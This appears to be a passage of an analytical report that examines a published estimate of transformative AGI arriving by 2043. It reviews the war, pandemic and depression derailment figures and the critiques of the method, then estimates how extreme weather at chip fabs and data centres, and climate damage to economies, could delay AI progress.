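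For 2100, the probabilities of the technical steps multiply to 57%, and the same three disasters lower the final estimate from 49% to 41%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think each disaster is less likely to prevent the technology from arriving by then, because there would be time to recover. But the disasters lower the 2100 forecast by more percentage points, because the technology is much more likely to be ready.

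The paper gives climate change and oil depletion no step of their own. It treats electricity mainly as a question of whether people can build enough power plants, and mentions fuel supplies as something a war could destroy. A shock like the closure of the Strait of Hormuz would therefore count only if it came with a war or caused a depression. Adding a climate and energy step with a pessimistic 80% chance of avoiding derailment would lower the 2043 result only from 0.40% to 0.32%, but it would lower a forecast of 50% to 40%.

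### War and depression

The derailment figures are the estimated chances that a disaster delays AGI past the deadline, so they are lower than the chances of the disasters themselves. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that if transformative AGI is on course to arrive by 2043, it will most likely arrive in the last five years of that period, so a delay of a few years would often be enough to miss the deadline.

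They put the chance of severe war at 40% and the chance that it would delay AGI past 2042 at 75%, which gives a 30% chance of derailment. Most of the risk comes from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC made the most advanced AI chips. Moving production to other companies or countries would take years, even if the fighting ended quickly.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of an invasion by collecting forecasts, which implied a 36% to 71% chance of conflict over Taiwan within fifteen years. The low figure comes from extrapolating a 14% chance over five years, but the original question was about a conflict that killed at least 100 people, which could fall well short of an invasion. Their own view leaned towards about 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They raised the combined figure to 40% because a country that saw a rival approaching AGI might attack before it lost its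 economic and military position.

They count one depression that slowed technology in about 200 years of American history, which gives a 10% chance of another in twenty years. They guess that half of such depressions would delay AGI past the deadline. One critic thought one in ten was more plausible, because the size of AI models and the number of patent applications had not visibly fallen after financial crises. That figure would raise the chance of avoiding derailment by a depression from 95% to 99%, which would barely change the final result.

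### The pandemic estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give natural and engineered pandemics each a 5% chance of derailing AGI. The chance that neither does so is 95% × 95%, or about 90%.

The paper's estimate for natural pandemics starts with a 1% annual risk of a pandemic like the influenza of 1918, taken from a study of past epidemics. This comes to 18% over twenty years. The paper doesn't give the chance that such a pandemic would delay AGI past 2042, but its final 5% estimate for a delay implies a little over one in four. In the other cases, the pandemic might come too late to matter, or vaccines and other countermeasures might limit the delay.

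The 18% looks too high compared with the other forecasts in the paper. About thirty superforecasters and subject experts, on a team that included Sanders, gave a median 3% chance, or about 0.1% a year, that a natural pandemic would kill at least 1% of humanity by 2050. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat this as a forecast of pandemics worse than that of 1918, but they also say that the 1918 pandemic killed about 1% of humanity, so it would have met the forecast's threshold.

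Their list of forecasts also contains an error. They give a 67% chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 within twenty years, based on an annual risk of 2%. At that rate the chance is 33%, and 67% is the chance of avoiding one. The error does not affect their result, because they use the figure for a pandemic on the scale of 1918.

For engineered pandemics, they compare three forecasts:

- A 2008 survey gave a 10% chance that one would kill over a billion people by 2100. At a constant rate, this is 2.3% by 2042.
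- Sanders's forecasting team gave a 3% chance that one would kill at least 1% of humanity by 2050, or about 2% by 2042.
- The philosopher Toby Ord gave a 3% chance that one would destroy humanity or its potential within a century, or about 0.6% in twenty years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply this by ten, on the guess that pandemics severe enough to derail AGI are ten times as likely, and get 6%.

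They start with this range of 2% to 6%. They consider halving the risk because some pandemics would strike too late or do too little damage, and doubling it because AI and better biotechnology could help people make pathogens. They settle on 5%, which is higher than the 3% chance they give elsewhere of an engineered pandemic killing about 1% of humanity within twenty years. Their estimate therefore depends heavily on AI increasing the danger.

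The 5% also covers laboratory accidents. One forecast they cite is a 10% chance that an accidental release will cause a bird flu pandemic before 2043. They give no separate figure for deliberate attack, but on their numbers it must be below 5%.

If we use the forecasting team's figure for natural pandemics and keep the other assumptions, the chance of avoiding derailment by pandemic rises from 90% to about 94%, and the overall estimate rises from 0.40% to 0.42%. The pandemic figures matter far more to someone who already thinks the technology is likely.

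### Objections to multiplying the steps

Critics who discussed the paper with Sanders online mostly attacked its method. Several said it committed the "multiple stage fallacy", in which a forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a probability below 100%. This is most misleading when the stages tend to succeed together. For example, the same general progress in AI could produce better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper operation and more capable robots.

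Sanders replied that the probabilities already account for this, because each is conditional on success in the earlier steps. Without progress towards AGI, for example, he would put the chance of enough chips and power much lower than 46%. This answers the objection that the paper treats the steps as independent, but not the problem of trade-offs between them. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and more capable AI can work with cruder robots. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each one to be above average. If the quantities are independent and symmetrical, this gives 3%, but the correct answer is 50%.

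Another critic argued that the paper applies its conditions in the wrong order. If the technical steps have only a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, in the futures where they do succeed, they probably succeed just before the deadline. That leaves little time for a disaster to derail AGI afterwards. Sanders explained that the technical steps describe a world without derailments, and the derailment steps estimate the chance that a disaster then derails it. This is a sensible way to define them, but the derailment probabilities must still be estimated for the world the technical steps describe. In a world that had greatly expanded chip production, factories outside Taiwan would probably make a larger share of the chips. Sanders conceded that his figure for war might be too high for this reason.

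The framework also has no steps for events that speed AI up. An international race, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI, or an investment boom could put the technology back on schedule. When the same critic assumed a 5% chance of this for each event, the estimate rose from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it would be about 3%. Sanders accepted that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers. A disaster that could delay AI could also speed it up. Another critic gave a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely.

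Some critics thought several steps were unnecessary. Dropping the requirements for low running costs and cheap robots raises the estimate to 4%, and also dropping the one for chips and power raises it to 9%. Sanders defended the robot requirement by pointing to the contest's definition, under which AI must do nearly all jobs, so an AI that hired people for physical work would not qualify. This disagreement is about what counts as transformative. Under the broader definition, AI could transform the economy well before it completed all the steps.

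The disasters may also overlap. One critic noted that the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were linked, while Sanders considered the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century fairly independent. The paper's figures give a 60% chance that none of the three kinds of disaster would cause derailment. If the disasters overlapped as much as possible, this chance would rise to 70%, and the final estimate would rise from 0.40% to 0.47%.

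The strongest of these objections concern the technical steps and the missing accelerations. Correcting the disaster estimates alone would leave the forecast below 1%.

### The technical steps in late 2026

AI progress since 2023 makes several of the technical probabilities look too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expected better hardware to improve this by at most a factor of 100 within fifteen years. If Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold annual gain is right, better algorithms alone cut the compute needed to train a model of given ability more than 200-fold in three years. The comparison is loose because the $25 limit mainly concerns the cost of running AI rather than training it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also allowed that AGI might need 10,000 times less computation than a brain.

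Power supply has grown quickly too. The paper gave a 95% chance that the world could supply about ten gigawatts for AGI by 2043 if AGI needed that much, and a 67% chance for a hundred gigawatts. By late 2026, AI compute was already drawing tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, although this was spread across many sites.

The surveys are also out of date. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task moved thirteen years earlier. That shift is far larger than the average delay of about a year that once-a-century disasters would add. Todd compared more recent predictions with results and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. However, faster progress in software is weak evidence of progress toward cheap robots, so AI that meets Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's full definition could still be far off.

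If a forecaster raised the technical probability from 1% to 50% but kept the paper's figures for war, pandemic and depression, disasters would lower the forecast by twenty percentage points, to 30%. But the disaster figures assume that the technology would otherwise arrive close to 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise reducing them substantially if AGI is likely within five or ten years.

Their figure for severe war, 40% over twenty years, implies a 12% chance over five years at the same annual rate. If AGI were otherwise due in 2031, a war in 2029 would have to delay it by more than a decade to push it past 2042, but a delay of about a year would be enough to make a forecast of 2031 wrong.

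## Extreme weather at chip factories and data centres

Climate disasters can delay AI most directly by stopping the factories that make its chips or the data centres that run them. Flood, drought, cold and storms have all disrupted the electronics industry since 2011. The worst disruption followed a flood in Thailand, when world shipments of hard drives fell by 29% for one quarter. A comparable loss of AI chips would delay AI by about two weeks, but chipmaking is so concentrated in Taiwan that a much larger loss is possible.

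### Why the hardware is vulnerable

Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that AI uses. In 2021 it made 22% of the world's semiconductor wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips (Mirando, 2021, *Can TSMC & Taiwan Manage Water To Save Global Electronics?*). Taiwanese foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, took 60% of all foundry revenue. The largest, TSMC, is a major supplier to Nvidia.

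Chip factories need constant power and very pure water. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over many weeks, so a short power cut can ruin weeks of work. Water rinses the wafers between steps, and impurities in it can spoil them. TSMC needs 156,000 tonnes of water a day, roughly a third of the water used in Taiwan's main science parks, according to KrASIA's *Taiwan's chip industry under threat as drought turns critical*.

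Some chipmaking materials come from only one or two places. Manufacturers melt silicon for chips in crucibles made from high-purity quartz, and 70% to 90% of that quartz comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, according to Particle.news' *Sibelco Resumes High-Purity Quartz Production in North Carolina Post-Hurricane*. Helium also has few sources, but fuel shortages threaten its supply more than weather does.

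### The Thai floods of 2011

Thailand was assembling about 40% of the world's hard drives when monsoon floods reached its factories in October 2011. Western Digital's plant at Bang Pa-in went under 1.8 metres of water on 15 October. Workers had stacked sandbags around it, but the water came in faster than they could pump it out. StorageReview's *Western Digital Offers Update on Thailand Factory Recovery Efforts and Market Effects* reports that the company finished pumping one building dry on 17 November and restarted production there on 30 November, 46 days after the flood. The plant needed another couple of months to return to normal capacity.

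Drive makers had encouraged their suppliers to build nearby, which saved money on transport and storage but meant the flood hit both at once. One of the flooded factories made only the tiny air filters that go inside drives. IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand's Flood* describes how Western Digital sent divers to retrieve equipment instead of waiting for the water to fall, and eventually restored about 80% of the damaged machinery. The company put its total costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

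Computer makers did not have enough drives in stock to wait out the flood, so by early 2012 they had to limit their own shipments, which hurt memory chip makers. According to figures from the market analysts iSuppli, reported by CDRinfo, the industry shipped 174 million drives in the quarter before the flood. Shipments were 29.1% below that level in the next quarter and 16.6% below it in the one after. The total shortfall over the two quarters was about 80 million drives, or six weeks of normal output.

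Competitors whose factories flooded less helped limit the loss. Seagate and Hitachi recovered sooner than Western Digital and Toshiba, according to The Register (2012). *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods* (Eddy, 2012) reports that by June 2012 iSuppli expected production to recover fully in the third quarter, but did not expect prices to return to their old level until 2014. Average prices had risen by about 28%, and the gross profit margins of Western Digital and Seagate rose from about 20% to about 30%. High prices hurt buyers for longer than the shortage did, but buyers as a group still received every drive the factories made.

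### Drought in Taiwan

In 2021 Taiwan had its worst drought in more than fifty years. Reservoirs in the centre and south fell below 5% of capacity, and the government planned to make companies in two chipmaking hubs cut their water use by 17% if no rain came. *Taiwan's drought is exposing just how much water chipmakers like TSMC use* (Barrett, 2021) reports that TSMC brought in water by truck and said repeatedly between February and May that the drought had not affected production. These are the company's own statements, but TSMC would have found it hard to hide a serious loss of output from customers and investors.

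Other chipmakers had higher costs. The Bangkok Post reports that Micron, an American memory chip maker, lost part of the water supply to one of its Taiwanese plants and had to pay for other sources. Chips are valuable enough to justify the expense. Morales predicted in AmCham Taiwan's *Water Shortage Threatens Taiwan's Tech Industry Development* (2021) that chipmakers would import water from Korea or Malaysia if they had to.

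Trucks can replace only part of a fab's water. If TSMC had to cut its use by 17% at every site, it would be short of about 26,500 tonnes a day, or 1,300 truckloads of 20 tonnes each. Replacing the whole supply would take 7,800 loads a day, and the water would have to be clean enough. The 2021 drought is therefore good evidence that chipmakers can cope with rationing, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if the reservoirs ran dry.

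Water has been tight since then. In a later dry spell, the Southern Taiwan Science Park asked companies to use 10% less water, according to Water Politics. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June 2026 that a month earlier he had been wondering whether the company should start using water trucks again (AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026)). Heavy rain then helped refill the reservoirs. They still held only about one month of safe storage, but officials expected the public supply to remain stable through September (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's water supply stable through September* (2026)).

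### Short stoppages in Texas and North Carolina

A chip factory can stay closed well after its utilities are restored. In February 2021 a winter storm overwhelmed the power grid in Texas, and Austin's utility asked large industrial customers to shut down so that it could supply homes. NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, closed its two Austin factories on 15 February. By 27 February they had power, gas and water again and staff could safely return, but NXP still had to repair damage and recalibrate its equipment. It announced on 11 March, 24 days after the shutdown began, that it had resumed initial operations (NXP, 2021).

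Samsung's Austin fab took more than a month to return to full capacity. The stoppage affected 71,000 wafers and cost the company $270 million to $360 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. It barely reduced the world's supply of chips, because the fab had only 1% to 2% of world foundry capacity for 300-millimetre wafers, the size modern fabs use (Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's S2 Fab Shutdown in Texas Expected to Impact 1% to 2%*). A month's output from such a plant is about 0.1% of what the world's foundries make in a year.

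Hurricane Helene hit the Spruce Pine quartz mines, a much more important site, in September 2024 but did little damage to them. Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, the two companies that mine and process the quartz, both stopped work on 26 September as the storm approached. The storm destroyed local roads and brought down power lines. Hunterbrook's *WE'VE GOT A LOT OF PEOPLE KILLED HERE*, based on visits to both quarries on 2 October, reported no production at either. Sibelco, however, reported only minor damage and said its stock of finished quartz was intact, according to Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*.

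Sibelco restarted production and shipments on 10 October, two weeks after it had stopped (Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* (2024)). The Quartz Corp took longer. Because there were stocks of quartz along the supply chain, a two-week halt at the mines did not have to interrupt production at the fabs. If a landslide or flood had destroyed the processing plants, those stocks might have run out before the plants could be rebuilt.

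### Heat and floods at data centres

Data centres have generally coped better with bad weather than fabs. Texas data centres kept running during the 2021 freeze, while the fabs in Austin shut down. Floods in Texas in 2025 forced some sites onto backup diesel generators and kept repair crews away, according to Fortune (2026). Generators can power a data centre through a short blackout, but in a long one they need trucks to deliver more fuel.

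Heat is harder to guard against because it strains a data centre's cooling and power supply at the same time. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and cooling equipment has to work harder to remove it when the air outside is hot. The equipment also fails sooner at high temperatures. Meanwhile, air conditioning in homes and offices leaves the grid with less spare power.

The known failures have been short or local. During London's 2022 heatwave, cooling systems failed at Google and Oracle sites and interrupted their services, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026). Western Europe had five heatwaves by mid-August 2026 (Gibson (2026), *Lessons learnt from Europe's scorching summer*). In that June's record heat, the chillers failed at a hospital's data centre in Portsmouth, England, and the hospital had to postpone some appointments and procedures (ServerNews (2026)).

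An outage of a few hours matters much less to AI research than to a hospital. Developers save copies of a model as they train it and can resume from the latest copy when power returns. Newer hardware also tolerates more heat. Nvidia has introduced servers that can run with coolant at 45°C, and each extra degree of coolant temperature cuts the energy needed for cooling by about 4%.

### Projections of future risk

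Estimates of the share of data centres at risk range from 6% to 79%, mainly because they count different things. According to The News International's *Europe's heatwave puts AI data centres under pressure* (2026), First Street, which sells climate-risk data, found that 79% of capacity across 97 data centre markets faces elevated risk from acute hazards such as floods, high winds and wildfires. "Elevated risk" could mean anything from an occasional repair bill to the loss of a building, so the figure doesn't measure how much computing time would be lost.

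XDI, which also sells climate-risk data, uses a narrower definition. Its *2026 Global Analysis of Planned Data Centres for Physical Climate Risk* (2026) models the damage that floods, storms, fires and other hazards could do to 2,595 planned data centres. It classes a site as high risk if the expected annual damage is at least 1% of the building's replacement cost. This measure excludes the servers inside, which can be worth far more than the building. Few operators publish their engineering plans, so XDI calculated each result twice, once for a weakly protected building and once for a strongly protected one.

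With weak protection, 154 of the planned sites, or 6%, are already at high risk in 2026. Of the 1,562 sites planned in the United States, 4% are at high risk with weak protection and 1% with strong protection. All six planned sites in Nouvelle-Aquitaine, in south-western France, are at high risk from coastal flooding even with strong protection.

For later decades, XDI used a very-high-emissions scenario, which it describes as a stress test. In that scenario, average damage risk in North America rises by 87% between 2026 and 2100. Most of this increase would come too late to affect AI forecasts.

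XDI's warnings about heat are more alarming. XDI rates at least three quarters of planned sites in Brazil, India, Mexico, Indonesia and Spain as being at high risk of disruption from heat, but it bases this rating on an industry standard that allows no more than 1.6 hours of downtime a year. A data centre could far exceed that limit and still train models for more than 99% of the year.

XDI estimated how much working time a sample of 138 existing and planned European data centres would lose to extreme weather, counting failures of roads, power lines and suppliers as well as direct damage. The average site would lose nearly 2%, or about a week a year, which is ten times the loss from direct damage alone. If all AI data centres lost 2% of their time every year, the world's usable compute would stay about eight days behind schedule rather than falling further back, because the lost share would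 be the same each year. If the loss tripled, as XDI projects by the end of the century, the lag would be about 25 days.

Severe weather was the largest cause of losses over the past three years among the data centres under construction that Zurich insures in the United States, according to The News International. An unfinished building is less protected from weather than a working one, so severe weather may slow AI partly by delaying new data centres.

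Severe drought may increasingly threaten chip production by disrupting the supply of copper, which fabs use for the wiring inside chips. The advisory firm PwC (2025) estimated that 32% of the world's chip production will rely on copper at risk from climate disruption by 2035, and 58% by 2050 if emissions do not decline. The 2035 figure is four times the share at the time of the study, according to Reuters' *Third of chip production could face copper supply disruptions by 2035* (2025). Copper mines need a steady supply of water, and shortages are already slowing production in Chile, the largest copper producer.

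PwC's figures measure how much production depends on threatened mines, but they don't estimate how much would stop. Chips contain very little copper, and chipmakers could outbid most other buyers in a shortage, much as they paid for trucked water in 2021. Power lines and transformers need far more copper, so a lasting shortage would probably slow data centre construction before it stopped a chip factory.

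Every company behind these projections sells products or services that worried clients might buy. Schneider Electric, which supplies equipment to data centres, published another projection in June 2026, estimating that nearly $400 billion of data centre capacity is at risk (BusinessGreen (2026)). The projections may still be right, but the companies' commercial interest is a reason to trust records of actual stoppages more than headline percentages.

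### The delay from a flood like Thailand's

The Thai floods are the worst recorded case, so they are a reasonable starting point for estimating a delay. Suppose that AI chip deliveries were 29% below trend in one quarter and 17% below in the next. If the stock of chips normally grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows 1.26-fold each quarter. Taking the stock before the disaster as 1, normal deliveries would be 0.26 in the first quarter and 0.32 in the second.

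missing chips = 0.29 × 0.26 + 0.17 × 0.32 = 0.13

stock after six months = 1.58 − 0.13 = 1.45

lag = ln(1.58 / 1.45) / ln 2.5 = 0.09 years

The stock of chips would be about five weeks behind schedule. If each year without new chips sets AI back by four to six months, five weeks would delay it by 11 to 17 days. The lag would then shrink even if fabs never made up the lost output, because the missing chips would be a smaller share of the stock as the total grows.

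The electronics industry has had one disruption of this size in the fifteen years since 2011. If AI chips faced disruptions at the same rate, the expected delay would be about three days over three years of work and two weeks over fourteen years. One event is very little evidence, though, and the industry it hit was less concentrated than advanced chipmaking is now.

### What a longer delay would take

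To cause a delay of months, extreme weather would have to stop most of the advanced fabs at once or keep some closed for a long time. The table applies the same calculation to larger losses. It assumes all AI chips depend on the affected fabs, so it overstates the effect of a disaster confined to Taiwan.

| Loss of chip deliveries | Stock of AI chips behind by | AI delayed by |
|---|---|---|
| 29% for three months, then 17% for three | 5 weeks | About 2 weeks |
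| Half for six months | 2.7 months | 4–6 weeks |
| All for three months, then half for three | 4 months | 6–9 weeks |
| All for a year | 12 months | 4–6 months |

A long drought could halve chip deliveries for six months. Taiwan relies on seasonal rain, and reservoirs in the dry south usually fall over the winter. If the rains failed two years in a row, the government might have to choose whether factories or households got water. It might favour the factories because Taiwan's economy depends heavily on chips, but the Austin utility put homes first when it ran short of power. A drought wouldn't destroy the factories, so they could restart when the water returned.

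A flood or typhoon that wrecked several fabs would be worse. Western Digital was able to take apart and clean most of its flooded machines, but the tools that print advanced chips work to much finer tolerances and would probably be harder to save. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced of these tools. Replacing many at once could take a year or more, which would put the delay in the last row of the table.

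Two unrelated disasters are very unlikely to coincide. If two sites each had a serious stoppage at random, once every fifteen years on average, stoppages would begin at both in the same quarter only about once in 900 years. But Taiwan's fabs share an island, a power grid and a rainy season, so one drought or grid failure could affect many of them. If every advanced fab in Taiwan lost a month's output, as Samsung's Austin fab did, AI would be delayed by at most about ten days to two weeks.

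### Defences and their limits

Companies tend to protect a good site after a disaster instead of leaving it. Western Digital built a three-metre wall around its Thai campus and moved its essential equipment off the ground floor. It also began some production in Malaysia, but it wanted to stay close to its suppliers.

Taiwan's government similarly plans to link the island's reservoirs so that it can move water to wherever it is short. President Lai Ching-te said in June 2026 that this work was nearly complete, but a senior water official said in October that the pipeline network would take another two to three years (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan aims to finish water pipeline network in 2-3 years* (2026)). The official's schedule would complete the network in 2028 or 2029, about when Hassabis expects AGI. The pipelines would help less in a drought that emptied reservoirs across the island than in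 a local shortage.

Recycling reduces how much fresh water fabs need, so they can run for longer on trucked supplies. During the 2021 drought, TSMC was building a plant in Tainan to treat industrial wastewater, which it expected to supply about half of the water it needed for chipmaking, according to TweakTown's *TSMC to build water plant in Taiwan, will help with chipmaking efforts*.

Factories in other countries offer the best protection against a disaster that affects all of Taiwan. TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona, which is also hot and dry but has a separate grid and rivers. But the company has repeatedly said that most of its production will stay in Taiwan, along with its research and development. If the Arizona fabs made a third of the world's AI chips, a three-month halt in Taiwan followed by three months at half output would set the world's stock back about two and a half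 months instead of four.

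## Climate damage to economies and states

A warmer climate could delay AI even if it damaged no chip factories or data centres. If warming made the world poorer and governments less stable, research would lose some of the money and order it needs. Economists' estimates of the damage from 3°C of warming range from about 3% of world output to more than half. If the highest estimate is right, warming would set AI investment back by only about two weeks over the next three years, because the climate changes little in that time, but could set it back by several years over thirty years.

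### Adding up losses by sector

The older way to estimate climate damage is to work out the losses in farming, health, energy use and other sectors, then add them up. The economist William Nordhaus introduced the best-known model of this kind, DICE, in 1992. In its latest version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, use this damage function:

share of output lost = 0.003467 × *T*²

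*T* is the warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius. The formula gives a loss of 3.1% at 3°C and 12.5% at 6°C. The world is on course for at least 2.4°C this century, according to the International Energy Agency's latest outlook (Evans 2026, *IEA*, Carbon Brief), and the formula gives a loss of 2% at that temperature.

Just over half of the 3.1% comes from published studies of particular kinds of damage. Barrage and Nordhaus add one percentage point for tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. They add another half point, based on judgement, for everything else. The published studies mostly leave out extreme weather and social unrest, so the formula is little help in judging how climate damage might weaken a government. Barrage and Nordhaus also warn against relying on it above about 4°C, where there is very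 little evidence.

### Comparing hot years with cool ones

A newer method estimates the effect of temperature from national economic records instead of sector by sector. *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015) compared warmer and cooler years within each of 166 countries between 1960 and 2010. It found that economies do best at an average annual temperature of about 13°C, so warming helps colder countries up to that point and harms hotter ones.

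They then applied this relationship to a future with very high emissions and found that world output in 2100 would be 23% lower than without climate change. The poorest 40% of countries would lose 75% of their average income, while the richest 20%, which are mostly cooler, would gain slightly. These estimates are uncertain, with a 29% chance that warming would raise world output. Their emissions scenario leads to over 4°C of warming, far more than current projections. Since they found that losses rise roughly linearly with temperature, the same method would give about half the loss at 2.4°C.

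### Lower output and slower growth

Much of the disagreement is about whether an economy returns to its old path after a hot year or stays permanently behind. Burke and colleagues found no sign of catching up, so in their projection each hot year does lasting harm and the losses accumulate.

Suppose an economy would grow by 3% a year without warming. If warming permanently lowered its output by 3% but left its growth rate unchanged, the economy would reach any given size about a year late. If warming instead reduced growth to 2.5% a year, after thirty years the economy would be 14% smaller than it would have been and about five years behind, and the delay would keep growing.

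More recent studies tend to find effects that last for years but eventually fade. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak et al., 2025) reran several of these studies with the same assumptions about warming and economic growth. The estimated losses to American output in 2100 ranged from 0.4% to 3.4%, a lower and narrower range than the studies had originally reported. The losses shrank dramatically when the effects on growth were assumed to be even slightly less than permanent. The result is especially relevant to AI because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, but it doesn't fully account for damage that reaches America through foreign suppliers and investments.

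### Damage from global temperature

Bilal and Känzig (2024) argue in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* that comparing countries with one another hides most of the damage. Burke and colleagues removed everything that affected all countries in the same year, so that an oil shock or financial crisis would not distort their results. But this also removed any harm that global warming causes everywhere at once.

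Bilal and Känzig studied what happened to the world economy after years when global temperature was unusually high. They found that a 1°C shock to global temperature lowers world output per person by 14% after six years (95% confidence interval 6% to 22%). The temperature shock partly fades, so they estimate that a permanent 1°C rise would lower output per person by more than 20%. The same method gave a loss of only 3% when they used national temperatures. They attribute the difference mainly to droughts, storms and other extremes, which follow global temperature, and especially ocean temperature, more closely than local temperature.

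By one estimate, if warming reached 3°C by 2100, output per person would be 53% lower than without further warming, with a range of 29% to 77%. Even with this loss, people in 2100 would be about twice as rich as in 2024 if incomes would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

The Economist's *Climate change presents major challenges in calculating its true costs* raised two objections to Bilal and Känzig's work. Natural swings in global temperature are usually around a tenth of a degree, far smaller than the warming to come, and some of the warm years coincided with financial crises in Latin America and Asia. The January 2026 version of their paper answers the second objection fairly well. It adds data back to 1860 and finds similar effects when it excludes El Niño, the Pacific warming that caused many of those warm years. The first objection is harder to answer, because no historical record can show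 whether two degrees of warming would do twenty times as much damage as a tenth of a degree.

### A retracted estimate

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated in *Nature* that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. They projected that incomes would be 19% lower after 26 years than they would be without climate change. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used the study in its climate scenarios, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

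Critics soon found two problems with the study (Retraction Watch, 2025). One group noticed anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. The study had projected a 62% loss of world output by 2100, about three times the loss projected by similar earlier studies, but removing Uzbekistan brought the result close to theirs. Christof Schötz, another researcher at the Potsdam Institute, argued that the study had treated regions with linked economies as independent evidence. Schötz said the results were no longer statistically significant once this was corrected.

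Kotz, Levermann and Wenz retracted the study in December 2025 because *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction. Their revised estimate for the first 26 years is 17%, with wider uncertainty. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says they will submit it for a new peer review. Schötz thinks the revision still ignores many links between regions. The revised figure is weak evidence for now. The episode also shows how much one small country's records can affect a global estimate.

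### What historical data can show

In *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, Curtin and Burgess (2026) doubt that economic history can ever settle how temperature affects economies, because the effect differs too much between countries and changes too much as they grow richer. A model that allowed for all these differences would have more unknowns than the data could determine, and a simpler model would be biased.

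Economic booms and disasters can also distort estimates of climate damage. *The Paper That Breaks Climate Economics* (Pielke, 2026) reports Curtin and Burgess's finding that six or nine observations out of about 6,500 account for a quarter to a third of the damage in prominent studies. These are years in which events such as the Rwandan genocide or an oil boom in Oman happened to coincide with unusual weather. Separately, Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2026) found that average temperature does little to predict GDP in data the models had not used.

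Heat reduces harvests and the amount of work people can do, and these losses add up even if no single curve describes them in every country. Pielke therefore goes too far in concluding that the relationship these studies try to measure does not exist. Curtin and Burgess themselves do not deny that emissions cause economic harm. A forecaster can reasonably treat Barrage and Nordhaus's estimate as a low case and Bilal and Känzig's as a high one, but has no good basis for saying where between them the true figure falls.

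| Estimate | Region and conditions | Output or income lost |
|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus | World, 3°C | 3% |
| Burke and colleagues | World in 2100, very high emissions | 23% |
| Kotz and colleagues, retracted | World after 26 years | 19% |
| Kotz and colleagues, revised | World after 26 years | 17% |
| Bilal and Känzig | World in 2100, 3°C | 53% |
| Kopits and colleagues | United States in 2100 | 0.4–3.4% |

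### From lost output to lost AI investment

AI investment has grown so quickly that a moderate cut would cost little time. Suppose that planned investment rises from $383 billion to $635 billion in a year, and that climate damage then cuts it by 10%. The time lost is

ln(1/0.9) / ln(635/383) = 0.21 years

or about two and a half months. AI itself would be delayed by only about one month, if a year without growth in compute costs four to six months of progress.

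That loss stays the same as long as investment keeps growing at its old rate of 66% a year. The same 10% cut causes a longer delay when investment grows more slowly. At 5% a year, recovering from the cut would take more than two years.

Past climate damage is already part of the trends that forecasters extrapolate, so only further warming can make their forecasts of transformative technology too early. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) puts current damage at about 1% of world GDP. Bilal and Känzig estimate that output per person would be more than 20% higher today if the world had not warmed since 1960. Whichever estimate is right, AI spending has risen sharply despite the damage.

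The planet has recently warmed by about 0.27°C a decade. If it continued at that pace from about 1.5°C today, the two estimates would imply these additional losses:

| Years from now | Further warming | Output lost (Barrage and Nordhaus) | Output lost (Bilal and Känzig) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08°C | 0.1% | 2% |
| 14 | 0.4°C | 0.4% | 8% |
| 30 | 0.8°C | 1% | 18% |

The last column overstates the short-term losses, because Bilal and Känzig find that the damage takes years to build up. If climate damage reduced AI investment in proportion to output, investment growing by 66% a year would be between one day and two weeks behind where it would otherwise have been after three years. If investment grew by only 5% a year, it would be between three months and four years behind after thirty years.

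Investment in AI might fall by less than world output, because much of it takes place in rich countries with mild climates. Bilal and Känzig's results suggest that hot and poor countries lose more, but the EDHEC Climate Institute points out that a method based on global temperature makes such differences harder to detect. But investment often falls by much more than output in a recession, so a series of climate-related financial crises could harm AI more than the same loss spread evenly over thirty years.

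### The chance of catastrophic warming

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* at the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security. They consider 2°C of warming likely and think it would be catastrophic for some places and regions, but not for the whole world. They put the chance of more than 4°C below 1%, and say that warming on that scale could be catastrophic globally. They are much more confident in temperature predictions for the near term than for later decades.

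Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers had neglected the worst climate scenarios. They defined extreme climate change as at least 3°C of warming by 2100 and asked whether it could set off a chain of famine, war and financial crisis that ended in worldwide catastrophe. They proposed a research programme on this question but did not estimate the probability. Kemp (2023) added that many ecological threats look worse as scientists learn more about them, and cited the rising concern in successive reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body.

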